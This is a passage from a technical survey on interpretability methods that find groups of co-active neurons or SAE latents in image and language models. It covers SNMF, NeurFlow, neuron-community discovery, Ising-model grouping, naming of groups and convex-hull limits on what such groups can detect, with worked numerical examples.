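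Two other methods in the paper work without labels. Discrete sequence chunking, which is for small networks, sorts each unit's activations into a few levels, writes the network's state at each step as a string of level numbers, and repeatedly merges strings that often follow one another. Unsupervised chunk discovery is for large networks. Wu and colleagues used it to learn 2,000 typical patterns of activity for each layer of Llama 3 8B as the model processed Jane Austen's *Emma*, and some of the patterns corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. They also changed the activity of groups found by population averaging to see how the model's text changed, which tests whether a group influences the text rather than whether it detects a concept.

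### Matching the method to the data

The choice between pairs, on-off states and averages depends mostly on what the researcher has to work with:

| | FCM | RDR | Population averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A few labelled examples | One input and a large unlabelled set | Many labelled examples |
| Negatives | None | All other inputs, or a chosen class | Labelled, to set the tolerance |
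| Silence as evidence | No | Yes | Yes, as a value near zero |
| Most suitable units | Sparse, one value per input | ReLU units | Units that vary around zero |

With only five pictures of doors, FCM is the only method that can be used without changes. Adding a set of ordinary unlabelled pictures would bring in RDR's main advantage, which is that it ignores units that behave the same way on everything. The researcher could use the labelled doors as positives, in place of the nearest neighbours, and the unlabelled pictures as negatives. Some of the unlabelled pictures would show doors too, but the effect would be limited. If 10% of them did, a unit that fired on every door and nothing else would still have a difference of 0.9. The researcher would probably have to drop the requirement that a unit have the same state on all positives, since labelled doors vary more than neighbours that the method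 picked for their similarity.

RDR is the natural choice when a researcher has no concept in mind and wants to know what a network treats as similar to a particular picture. It also suits SAE latents, which are inactive on most inputs. Nearly all of them would have the same state on every positive example, but the comparison with negative examples would rank the always-inactive ones last. Population averaging would keep thousands of these inactive latents, and "cheese" in an unfamiliar context could fail the test because it activated a few of them. In a gated language model, researchers would need to split each neuron into a positive and a negative unit before using RDR.

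Population averaging makes most sense for the residual stream, where firing has no natural definition and text provides many labelled words. But the units it selects there depend on the choice of axes. As with MLP outputs, a concept may have a stable direction spread over many units, each of which varies too much to pass the tolerance rule. A linear probe could find that direction from the same labels.

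## Finding groups of co-active units without labels

FCM, RDR and population averaging start from a named concept or a chosen picture. To find concepts that nobody thought to look for, researchers run a network on many unlabelled inputs, search the activations for groups of units that are repeatedly active together, and then work out what each group stands for.

### Splitting a table of activations

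Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) to find groups in the MLP layers of language models. They recorded the activations in a table A, with a row for each unit and a column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

Each column of Z is a group, with a weight for every unit. Each column of Y lists how much of each group one token contains. (In the study by Colin and colleagues, Z held the amounts instead.) The weights in Z can be negative because MLP activations can be, but the amounts in Y must be zero or more. Earlier work on pictures found that this kind of constraint tends to produce recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses.

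Here are made-up activations of four units on four pictures:

| | Distant door | Nearby door | Key | Distant door and key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Two groups are enough to reproduce this table exactly. Their weights (Z) are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
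| Unit 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | −1 |

and their amounts in each picture (Y) are:

| | Distant door | Nearby door | Key | Distant door and key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The activations on the last picture are the sum of the two groups: (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 3, −1) = (2, 2, 3, −1). The algorithm receives only the numbers, so a person still has to notice that group 1 appears in the pictures with doors. Unit 2 belongs to both groups and can't distinguish a door from a key alone, but the factorisation attributes half of its activation on the last picture to each group.

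To find Z and Y, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The first step computes the groups that best fit the current amounts, with a small constant λ to keep the calculation stable. The second step adjusts the amounts. The symbol ⊙ and the division work entry by entry, [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a table, and [ ]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The ratio under the root is above 1 where a larger amount would improve the fit and below 1 where a smaller one would. Multiplying by the root never makes an amount negative.

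Suppose the starting guess for Y is right except that it gives the nearby door 1 of group 1 instead of 2. With λ at zero, the first step gives the groups (2.8, 1.4, 0, 0) and (−0.4, 0.8, 3, −1). The second step changes the amounts of group 1 from 1, 1, 0, 1 to 0.85, 1.20, 0, 0.93. The nearby door now has 1.4 times as much of group 1 as the distant door, and further rounds bring the ratio closer to 2. Only the ratio matters, because doubling a group's weights and halving its amounts leaves the product unchanged. An amount that starts at zero stays at zero, so a real run starts from random positive amounts.

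Shafran and colleagues also made the groups sparse. During training, they kept only the largest 1% of weights in each group by absolute value and set the rest to zero. An MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so each group contains about 143.

A perfect fit doesn't guarantee the right groups. Replacing group 1 with (2, 0, −3, 1) and changing the amounts of group 2 to 1, 2, 1, 2 would also produce the table above. Every picture would then contain some of the "key" group, including the two without a key. A preference for sparse groups favours the first solution, which has five nonzero weights while the second has six, but in a layer with thousands of units several sparse solutions could fit about equally well. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the starting values and got similar scores from all of them, so the quality of the groups doesn't depend much on the starting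 point, although different groups could still have similar scores.

### The groups as concept detectors

Shafran and colleagues used activations from only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE latents with descriptions, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. Without using the concept labels, they factorised the activations from several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and the older, smaller GPT-2 Small into 100 to 400 groups per layer.

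For each group, they showed GPT-4o-mini the passages with the largest amounts of that group and asked for a description. One group in Llama turned out to respond to the word "resonate", and another to the idea of implementing or establishing something, as in "the police enacted curfews". They then generated five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones on unrelated topics. The evidence score for a sentence was the highest cosine similarity between the group's weights and the activations on any of its tokens. The group's detection score was

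log (average over the five fitting sentences / average over the five neutral sentences).

If the two averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is log 3, or 1.10. If they are equal, it is 0.

In the layers of Llama and Gemma that they compared, more than 75% of the groups had a positive score. A meaningless group would have a positive score about half the time, so most of the descriptions captured something real. But a positive score only requires a higher average on sentences that fit the description than on neutral ones. It doesn't show that any threshold separates the two sets, and unrelated neutral sentences are the easiest to reject.

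The score varied a good deal between layers, with means in Llama of 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. If these are natural logarithms, the fitting sentences typically matched about 20 times as well as the neutral ones in the first layer and only 1.6 times as well in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because attention has mixed in less information from other tokens by that point. For the same reason, a group there may do little more than recognise a word, as with "cheese" in the early layers.

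Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with two kinds of SAE. SNMF's scores were comparable to or better than those of large public SAEs, which other researchers had trained on MLP outputs. SNMF also did better than small SAEs with 100 latents, trained on the same 200 sentences. Neither comparison is quite even. The small SAEs were hard to train on so little data, and many of their latents fired too often or never, although the researchers trained 252 of these SAEs to find good settings. For the public SAEs, the test used 100 latents drawn at random, which could include obscure ones. Those SAEs had also been trained on far more varied text, whereas the SNMF groups came from sentences that a language model had written to illustrate particular concepts, and the test sentences were similar. The descriptions may also have differed in quality, since those for the public SAEs came from Neuronpedia.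 The researchers suggest that SNMF scored well partly because Y makes it easy to see what a group responds to.

SNMF's main practical advantage is that it can find usable groups from a few hundred sentences. It is unclear whether it works as well with thousands of groups, because Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 in their benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Shafran and Geva co-wrote, also describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs at small scale and notes that large-scale comparisons are still limited.

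The 1% limit on weights matters less for detection than for changing the model's output. With 10% of the weights, detection scores were higher in four of the six Llama layers tested, but the differences were small compared with the variation between groups. The sparser groups were better at steering the model's output.

### Merging fine groups into broader ones

A factorisation with 400 groups might have separate ones for Saturday and Sunday. To find out whether these belong to something broader, Shafran and colleagues factorised the groups themselves. If Z₀ and Y₀ are the first groups and amounts, the next round finds

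Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁, and therefore A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀,

where Z₁ has fewer columns than Z₀. Each column of Z₁ is a broader group, and Y₁ lists how much of it each fine group contains. Multiplying Y₁ by Y₀ gives the amount of each broad group in each token. Suppose the "Saturday" group contains 0.5 of a "weekend" group. A token with 2 of the "Saturday" group then has 1 of the "weekend" group from that source.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small with 200 sentences about units of time, reducing the number of groups from 400 to 200, 100 and then 50. The groups for single days merged into groups for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. One intermediate group was active for Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". Similarly, a latent in a small SAE often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one.

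Factorising 400 groups into 200 always produces a hierarchy, whether or not the network has one, and the researchers chose most of the displayed hierarchies by hand. A further test makes chance a less likely explanation for the hierarchies. The researchers amplified each broad group in Llama, which made more likely 46% of the tokens that its fine groups promoted most strongly, compared with 5% when they paired fine groups with a random group. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

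### Clustering units that respond to the same pictures

Another way to find groups is to compare what different units respond to. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, do this for image classifiers, one class at a time:

1. Take pictures that the network assigns to the class, such as "great white shark", and cut them into patches of several sizes.
2. Start from the output unit for the class and find the 50 patches that activate it most.
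3. In the layer below, pick the 16 units with the most influence on its response to those patches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every unit picked, going down through the layers.
5. Sort each unit's 50 patches into clusters of patches that activate the network similarly.
6. Combine similar clusters from different units. The units that contributed to a combined cluster form a group.

Suppose unit A responds to fins and open water, unit B to fins, and unit C to open water and teeth. Sorting the patches separates A's fin patches from its water patches, so A can join B in a "fin" group and C in a "water" group. A polysemantic unit can therefore belong to several groups, as in SNMF.

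Cao and colleagues call the units from step 3 core concept neurons. Ideally, these would be the units whose removal changes the list of 50 patches most. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers estimate each unit's influence from how the activation of the unit above changes as the lower unit's activation rises from zero to its actual value.

A group's evidence score for a new picture is the geometric mean of its units' activations, each divided by the highest activation of that unit in the data:

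M = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

Activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.80. If the third falls to 0.001, the score falls to 0.09, whereas the ordinary average would still be 0.57. Like a triplet in FCM, the group counts as active only if all its members are, but M also reflects how strongly they respond.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). In 15,000 cases per layer, they compared removing the core neurons with removing a random set of the same size. Removing the core neurons nearly always had a larger effect on which patches the unit above responded to. For 50 classes, they then silenced either the core neurons or the same number of random neurons. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, silencing the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons also preserved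 accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

These results support step 3 more than step 6. They show that the selected neurons matter to the class, but not that the method sorted them into the right groups, since any other grouping of the same neurons would have given the same results. A comparison with random groupings of the core neurons would test the clustering.

The evidence for individual groups comes mostly from case studies. When ResNet50 wrongly labelled pictures "bee", two groups that seemed to stand for pink petals and green backgrounds were usually highly active. Silencing either group changed the prediction, whereas silencing random neurons made almost no difference. The pictures whose "bee" score fell most when each group was silenced showed petals for one group and green backgrounds for the other. This is better evidence for the names than the original patches, because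 it comes from a different measurement.

### Neurons that influence the output together

Cao and colleagues had to choose a class to start from. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups that recur across ten million varied prompts. For each prompt, they picked the five neurons in each layer with the highest scores for influence on the model's next token. A neuron's score was

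|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|,

where h is its activation and p is the probability of the token the model considers most likely. The score estimates how much log p would change if the activation fell to zero.

They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared on these lists together. Unlike FCM, their method corrected for how often each neuron appeared overall, using a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the joint count exceeds its expected value. Suppose two unrelated neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts. They would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a z-score of at least 8, so this pair would need about 1,250 joint appearances.

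Like lift, the z-score can be very high for rare neurons, so Shilov and colleagues also required each pair to appear together at least five times. They linked the pairs that passed both tests and used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting network of neurons into densely connected groups.

The researchers tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient for what one or more layers contributed to a prediction. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed. A smaller experiment with one million prompts compared ways of picking the neurons. Groups picked using the influence score passed on 9.94% of test prompts, compared with 2.91% when the researchers shuffled neurons between these groups. Picking neurons by activation alone did no better than shuffling, with pass rates between 2.53% and 2.74%.

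This result matters for all methods that rely on units firing together, because neurons that are strongly active on the same inputs may have little effect on what the model does next. However, the test required the neurons to influence the model's behavior, so the groups chosen by activation may still have been good detectors.

The groups that passed also represented concepts less often than SNMF's groups seem to. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3%, and another 19.5% lowered the probability of a particular word, such as "fraction". Only 9.0% were about a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. These results are partly due to the researchers measuring influence only on the next token.

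### Grouping SAE latents that fire together

Because an SAE often spreads a concept over several latents, researchers have applied the same grouping methods to latents. They first have to choose the span of text within which two latents count as firing together.

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), two latents count as firing together if both fire anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A latent for "goalkeeper" and one for "penalty" might never fire on the same token, but would often fire in the same block. Groups built this way tend to reflect the subject of a document, and latents for mathematics and computer code formed a cluster of their own. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes similar topic groups. The latents that usually fired alongside a given latent were more active when a new document continued the subject of the previous one than when the subject changed, and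 the difference lasted up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the given latent itself, so the group indicated the subject better than any one member.

Counting co-activations on single tokens gives narrower groups. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups latents into families, each with a general latent as the parent and specific latents as its children. The children fire together with the parent but rarely with one another, so an algorithm that requires every pair in a group to be co-active would split up the family.

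In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by a few similar examples. They collected the five most active latents on each token in every layer, and linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a group.

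A correlation above 0.9 is easier to reach than it seems when it is measured on one short prompt. If two latents each fire only on the token "China" in that prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts. To address this in the country and translation tasks, Deng and colleagues kept only the latents shared by a concept's groups across different questions. The group for China was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, which is hard to explain by coincidence.

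They tested the groups by silencing one and amplifying another. For example, they silenced the group for China, amplified the one for Nigeria and checked whether the model gave the answer for Nigeria. The swap worked in an average of 96% of cases for ten countries, 75% for 11 words in translation questions and 48% for eight verbs. Choosing the groups involved some supervision. In the country task, the researchers decided which group represented each concept partly by how the answers changed when they silenced it. In the other two tasks no single group was enough, so they combined several.

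### Latents that avoid each other

Some latents for the same concept rarely fire together. For example, an SAE may divide the continuous range of temperatures among latents for cold, mild and hot. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of division in Llama 3.1 8B for years and days of the week, though the latents often overlapped. A method that groups latents only by joint firing will put those that don't overlap in different groups.

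Bhalla and colleagues used a formula from physics called the Ising model, which describes how likely each combination of firing and silent latents is:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The value hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. If A fires with B, and B with C, then A and C will be correlated, but J between them can still be zero. A strongly negative J means that each latent is much less likely to fire when the other does. The researchers grouped latents using strong values of either sign, so latents for cold and hot can end up together.

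They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three concepts most clearly. Ordinary correlation between activations failed to separate them, as did comparing the directions that the latents represent. This test was small, and the researchers had already matched the nine latents to known concepts. But when they applied the Ising model to a whole SAE without labels, it also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements.

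It takes a lot of text to detect that two latents fire together less often than chance. If two unrelated latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they fire together on about one token in a million, so never seeing them together in a few thousand sentences is little evidence that they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training a workaround. They think a successor to SAEs that learns whole ranges of values from the start would be better.

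### Giving a group a name

All these methods produce lists of units, which someone then has to interpret. The most direct way is to look at the inputs on which a group is most active. SNMF makes these inputs easy to find, because tokens can be ranked by their values in the group's row of Y. NeurFlow provides the patches it used to build each group.

When there are thousands of groups, researchers usually have a language model read each group's examples and propose a name. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the patches and explain how the groups in one layer contributed to those in the next. Shilov and colleagues gave a newer language model up to 100 prompts per group, along with the studied network's predictions before and after they silenced the group. Including these predictions is useful because they show what the group does, in addition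 to when it is active.

A third source of names is the model's vocabulary. Multiplying a group's weights by the MLP's output matrix gives what the group adds to the residual stream, and the model's final layer converts this into a higher or lower score for every token. The group's name then comes from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For their steering tests, Shafran and colleagues named groups in early layers from input examples and groups in later layers from the vocabulary, based on earlier evidence that each method works better in those layers.

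The two kinds of name can differ for the same group. One group that Shilov and colleagues found is active after the article "an" and promotes words that begin with a vowel. It would be named "an" based on its inputs and "words starting with a vowel" based on its outputs. Someone who wants a detector needs the first name, while someone who wants to change the model's text needs the second. The group that suppresses "fraction" is harder to name from its inputs, because the word may not appear in any prompt where the group is active.

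Naming a group from the descriptions of its individual members can give a badly wrong name. Deng and colleagues looked up the Neuronpedia descriptions of the latents in their groups. In the groups from prompts about Spain, no description mentioned Spain, so a keyword search for "Spain" would have missed the latents the model used to answer questions about it. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland, and some groups for translation languages appeared to be about programming.

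A person therefore has to read the examples as well as the name. If all the passages in a "historical documents" group also contain the word "ancient", the name may be too broad. The top examples show only the strongest activity, so the person should also look at inputs where the group is moderately active, and at inputs that fit the name but don't activate the group. Some groups have no sensible name, but a language model asked to find a common theme will often supply one anyway. Shilov and colleagues included an "other" category for this reason, and still warn that their labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

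### Choosing the number of groups

The number of groups affects what each group means, but how well the groups reproduce the data is a poor guide to choosing that number. In SNMF without the sparsity limit, more groups always allow at least as good a fit, and with one group per token the fit is perfect, because each group can copy one token's activations. Shafran and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 groups. Detection scores generally rose with the number of groups, since narrower groups are easier to describe precisely. In layer 12 of Gemma the scores fell, perhaps because there were more groups than meaningful concepts in that layer. Factorising the groups again makes the choice less important, because it gives coarse and fine versions of the same concepts.

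Cao and colleagues let the data decide how many clusters to sort a unit's patches into. They used the silhouette score, which for each patch compares a, its average distance to the other patches in its own cluster, with b, its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means the patch would fit about as well in the other cluster. The best number of clusters is the one with the highest average score. This works well when clusters are compact and far apart, but it helps little with something like temperature, which varies continuously.

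The Leiden algorithm has a resolution setting instead of a setting for the number of groups. The resolution determines how strongly the members of a group must be connected, so a higher resolution gives smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 resolutions and found that no single one was best for everything. The best one alone produced groups that passed their tests on 5.74% of prompts, six together reached 10.28%, and all 14 reached 10.37%. The algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group at each resolution, but combining resolutions means that a neuron that takes part in two concepts can join one group at a low resolution and a different group at a high one.

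## How many units to combine, and which concepts no group can isolate

These methods produce groups of very different sizes. RDR worked well with 9 to 15 units, and an SNMF group in Llama 3.1 8B has about 143. In the maze, the number of pairs made no significant difference to FCM once there were at least two. A larger group is usually more specific but can miss more real examples, and there are some concepts that no group can isolate, whatever its size.

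### What an extra unit does

Suppose a detector reports a door only when every unit in its group fires. Adding a unit can remove matching pictures but can't add any, so recall and the false positive rate either fall or stay the same. Precision can rise or fall. If 40 pictures match and 20 of them show doors, adding a unit that removes 15 false matches and 2 doors raises precision from 0.50 to 0.78, while adding one that removes 5 false matches and 10 doors lowers it to 0.40.

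Recall can fall quickly when latents are combined. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using 26 concepts, each the set of tokens that begin with a particular letter. For each letter, they collected every latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens and required all of them to fire together. The combined group matched less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases for SAEs that use ReLU, and in 84% of cases for Top-K SAEs, which let only the k highest-scoring latents fire on each input. Recall fell because each latent missed different tokens, and the group misses any token that one of its latents misses.

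A weighted score with a threshold tolerates some missing units. The cost of this tolerance depends on how often the units fire by chance.

### Matches by chance

If 8 of 256 units, chosen at random, fire on each input, a given pair fires together on 8/256 × 7/255 of inputs, or about 0.086%. Two independent units that each fire on half of inputs fire together on 25%.

Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, give the general formula. They were modelling how a branch of a nerve cell recognises a pattern from a small sample of the active cells, but the arithmetic is the same. If a of n units fire at random, the probability that at least θ of a group of s units are among them is

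P = Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a), summed from b = θ to s,

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. The table applies this to a group of five units, each of which fires on 90% of doors, independently of the others:

| Units that must fire | Doors matched | Chance match, 8 of 256 units active | Chance match, each unit active half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 59% | 1 in 157 million | 3% |
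| At least 4 | 92% | 1 in 506,000 | 19% |
| At least 3 | 99% | 1 in 5,100 | 50% |

Tolerating missing units, like FCM's lenient threshold, works in a sparse layer but not in a dense one. Ahmad and Hawkins also found that a small sample of units can't recognise patterns reliably when half of all units are active. They recommend a threshold of 9 to 20 active units for populations of 10,000 to 200,000 cells. The maze network is too small for this advice, because a typical frame has only eight active units in total.

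Real units fire together more often, on average, than units firing at random, because the number of active units varies from frame to frame and crowded frames contain far more pairs. If a is the number of active units in a frame, the share of frames in which two units fire together, averaged over all pairs, is the mean of a(a − 1) divided by 256 × 255. In the frames that Clay and colleagues measured, a had a mean of about 8 and a variance of 13.12, which gives about 0.11%, a quarter more than the random figure. Individual pairs can differ from the random figure much more. The busiest unit, which fired on more than half of all frames, would fire together with an unrelated unit of average activity on about 1.7% of frames, or 20 times the random figure.

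The more serious problem is that false matches come from things that resemble the concept. Suppose three "door" units each fire on 3% of frames without doors. If they were independent, all three would fire together on about 1 such frame in 37,000. But if all three also respond to windows, and windows appear in 2% of these frames, the detector is wrong on at least 2% of them, and adding a fourth unit that responds to windows doesn't remove those errors. Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that their equations assume uncorrelated activity and that correlation makes overlaps more likely, so their formula is best read as a lower limit on the errors to expect.

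### Concepts as regions with flat sides

Geometry determines whether the right unit could exist. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires when the weighted sum of the activations it receives, plus a constant, is above zero. With two input activations, it fires on all inputs on one side of a straight line. With more activations, the line becomes a flat boundary of higher dimension. A whole group fires together on the intersection of its units' regions, which is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

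Suppose that keys lie within distance 1 of the origin of a plane, doors fill a ring between distances 2 and 3, and lamps cluster tightly around the point (6, 0). One latent that fires when x > 4 separates the lamps from the keys and doors.

No single latent can separate the keys, because doors surround them. Four latents can, if they fire when x < 1.2, x > −1.2, y < 1.2 and y > −1.2. Together they mark out a square that contains all the keys and no doors. With 100 keys and 300 doors spread evenly over the ring, each added latent removes more doors:

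| Latents that must fire | Keys matched | Doors matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1.2 | 100 | 198 | 0.50 |
| and x > −1.2 | 100 | 96 | 0.68 |
| and y < 1.2 | 100 | 48 | 0.81 |
| and y > −1.2 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

All four latents are polysemantic, since each fires on every key and about two-thirds of the doors, yet the group is perfectly selective.

Doors are hard to isolate because any latent that fires on all of them also fires on the key at (0, 0). That point lies halfway between the doors at (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), so a latent's weighted sum there is the average of its sums at those two doors. If both sums are high enough for the latent to fire, so is their average. Combining even a thousand latents that fire on all doors would therefore not separate the doors from that key.

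Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Let C be a concept and D all the other inputs in the data. A single latent can separate C from D exactly when

hull(C) ∩ closure(hull(D)) = ∅,

so that the two hulls don't meet. Some finite group of latents can separate them exactly when

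hull(C) ∩ closure(D) = ∅,

so that the concept's hull contains no non-concept points, nor any points that these approach without limit. The second condition is weaker because different latents can exclude different parts of D. Both theorems assume a finite number of concepts, each of which is a bounded set that includes its own boundary.

The closure of a set adds the points that its members come arbitrarily close to. A finite collection of pictures has no such extra points, so closures make no difference there, but they matter for continuous quantities. Suppose "dark" means a brightness from 0 to 1, including 1, and the data also contain every brightness above 1 and up to 2. The two sets don't overlap, but a latent that fires at exactly 1 must also fire slightly above 1, so no latent can separate them perfectly. In practice the loss is negligible, because a latent can fire on everything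 below 1 and miss only that single value.

Concepts can also fail the conditions to different degrees. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this by the largest number of competing examples that one flat boundary can exclude while keeping every example of the concept. In the example above, a boundary that keeps every key can exclude at most about 37% of the doors, while one that keeps every door can't exclude any keys.

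Such obstacles are less common in high dimensions than a two-dimensional picture suggests. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 769 points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) argues that even large random sets tend to be linearly separable in high dimensions, and *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for separating two classes of random points with a convex region. A concept that passes the hull test on a few hundred pictures may therefore fail it on the next few thousand.

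A close fit also takes more latents in high dimensions. If a concept fills a smooth, rounded region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that m latents can match its outline with an error that shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r − 1)). Halving this bound takes about 1.4 times as many latents in two dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16.

### Joining several groups

The theorems cover only detectors that require every unit in one group to fire. A researcher can still detect the doors in the ring by splitting them into parts. Four latents that fire when x > 1.2, x < −1.2, y > 1.2 and y < −1.2 respectively each fire on some of the doors and none of the keys, and each door activates at least one of them. The detector can report a door when any of the last three fires, or when the first fires together with a latent that fires when x < 4, which excludes the lamps.

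*Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes* (2018) points out that such a split always exists for finite sets that don't overlap, because in the worst case every example can be its own part. The definition then only lists the examples and may not cover new ones. A threshold on a weighted score also gives some of this flexibility, because different subsets of units can reach the threshold.

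In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the "any of these" rule on SAEs for two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using labels for bird attributes and for objects in everyday scenes. Their algorithm picks the latent that best matches the concept, then adds the one that best matches the examples still uncovered, and stops after three latents or when F1 no longer improves. These groups consistently matched the labels better than the best single latent.

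Under this rule, by contrast, adding a latent can raise recall and the false positive rate but never lower them. The rule suits a concept that an SAE has divided among several latents, but not one that combines other concepts. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly", which the SAE represents with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Reporting the concept when either latent fires would also match striped wings, so both should have to fire.

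They also found that SAEs with random, untrained weights matched the labels better as the number of latents grew, simply because there were more candidates. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. A search over pairs or larger groups needs this correction even more, since it has far more candidates.

### Counting possible definitions

With d units and at most k of them per definition, the number of different definitions is

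C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k).

For 256 units, this gives 256 groups of one unit, 32,896 of at most two and about 2.8 million of at most three. Zhang and colleagues use this sum as an upper limit on how many concepts a layer can represent if each concept needs its own group. By the same sum, a layer needs at least 10,000 units to represent 10,000 concepts with one unit each, 141 with groups of at most two and 40 with groups of at most three.

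Reaching the limit would require every subset to pick out a different, useful set of inputs, and most don't. In the maze network, about 23 of the 256 units never fired in 8,400 frames, which reduces the 32,896 definitions to about 27,000. A frame with eight active units contains 56 active triplets, so 8,400 such frames could contain at most 470,000 of the 2.8 million triplets, and the rest would match nothing. Other subsets match identical inputs, for instance when one unit fires whenever another does.

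Subsets that match something distinct may still not correspond to a concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B that fired together at least five times as often as chance. For 37 pairs, a language model could write a short rule that predicted the shared tokens well (an F1 above 0.7 on new tokens). In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs of arranging and sorting, and together they picked out verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". Six pairs had no describable pattern. Pairs drawn at random would probably do worse, since these 120 were chosen for firing together.

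### F1 as the group grows

To test the theory on trained SAEs, Zhang and colleagues ranked latents by how well each one matched a concept alone, then required the top N to fire together. They first tried this on clusters of points on a plane. For an outer cluster, the best SAE had a single latent with an F1 of 1. In SAEs trained to be sparser or less sparse, no single latent had quite the right boundary, but three together matched the cluster closely. At an average of nine active latents per input, combining the three raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.996. Needing several units therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept is geometrically complicated.

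For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven. In a Top-K SAE, it rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, and scores varied considerably between runs. As with RDR, ranking latents one at a time can pick redundant ones. An exhaustive search scored only slightly higher but used fewer latents, so these groups are larger than necessary.

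The researchers then turned to real data. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes, which they represented by 768 activations from the image network DINOv3. The other dataset consisted of sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with the review's rating from one to five stars and represented by 1,536 numbers from a text model. They tried groups of up to 20 latents:

| Concept | SAE | F1 with one latent | Best F1 with a group | Latents in that group |
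|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer cluster | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Tench (a fish), Imagenette | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences, Yelp | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

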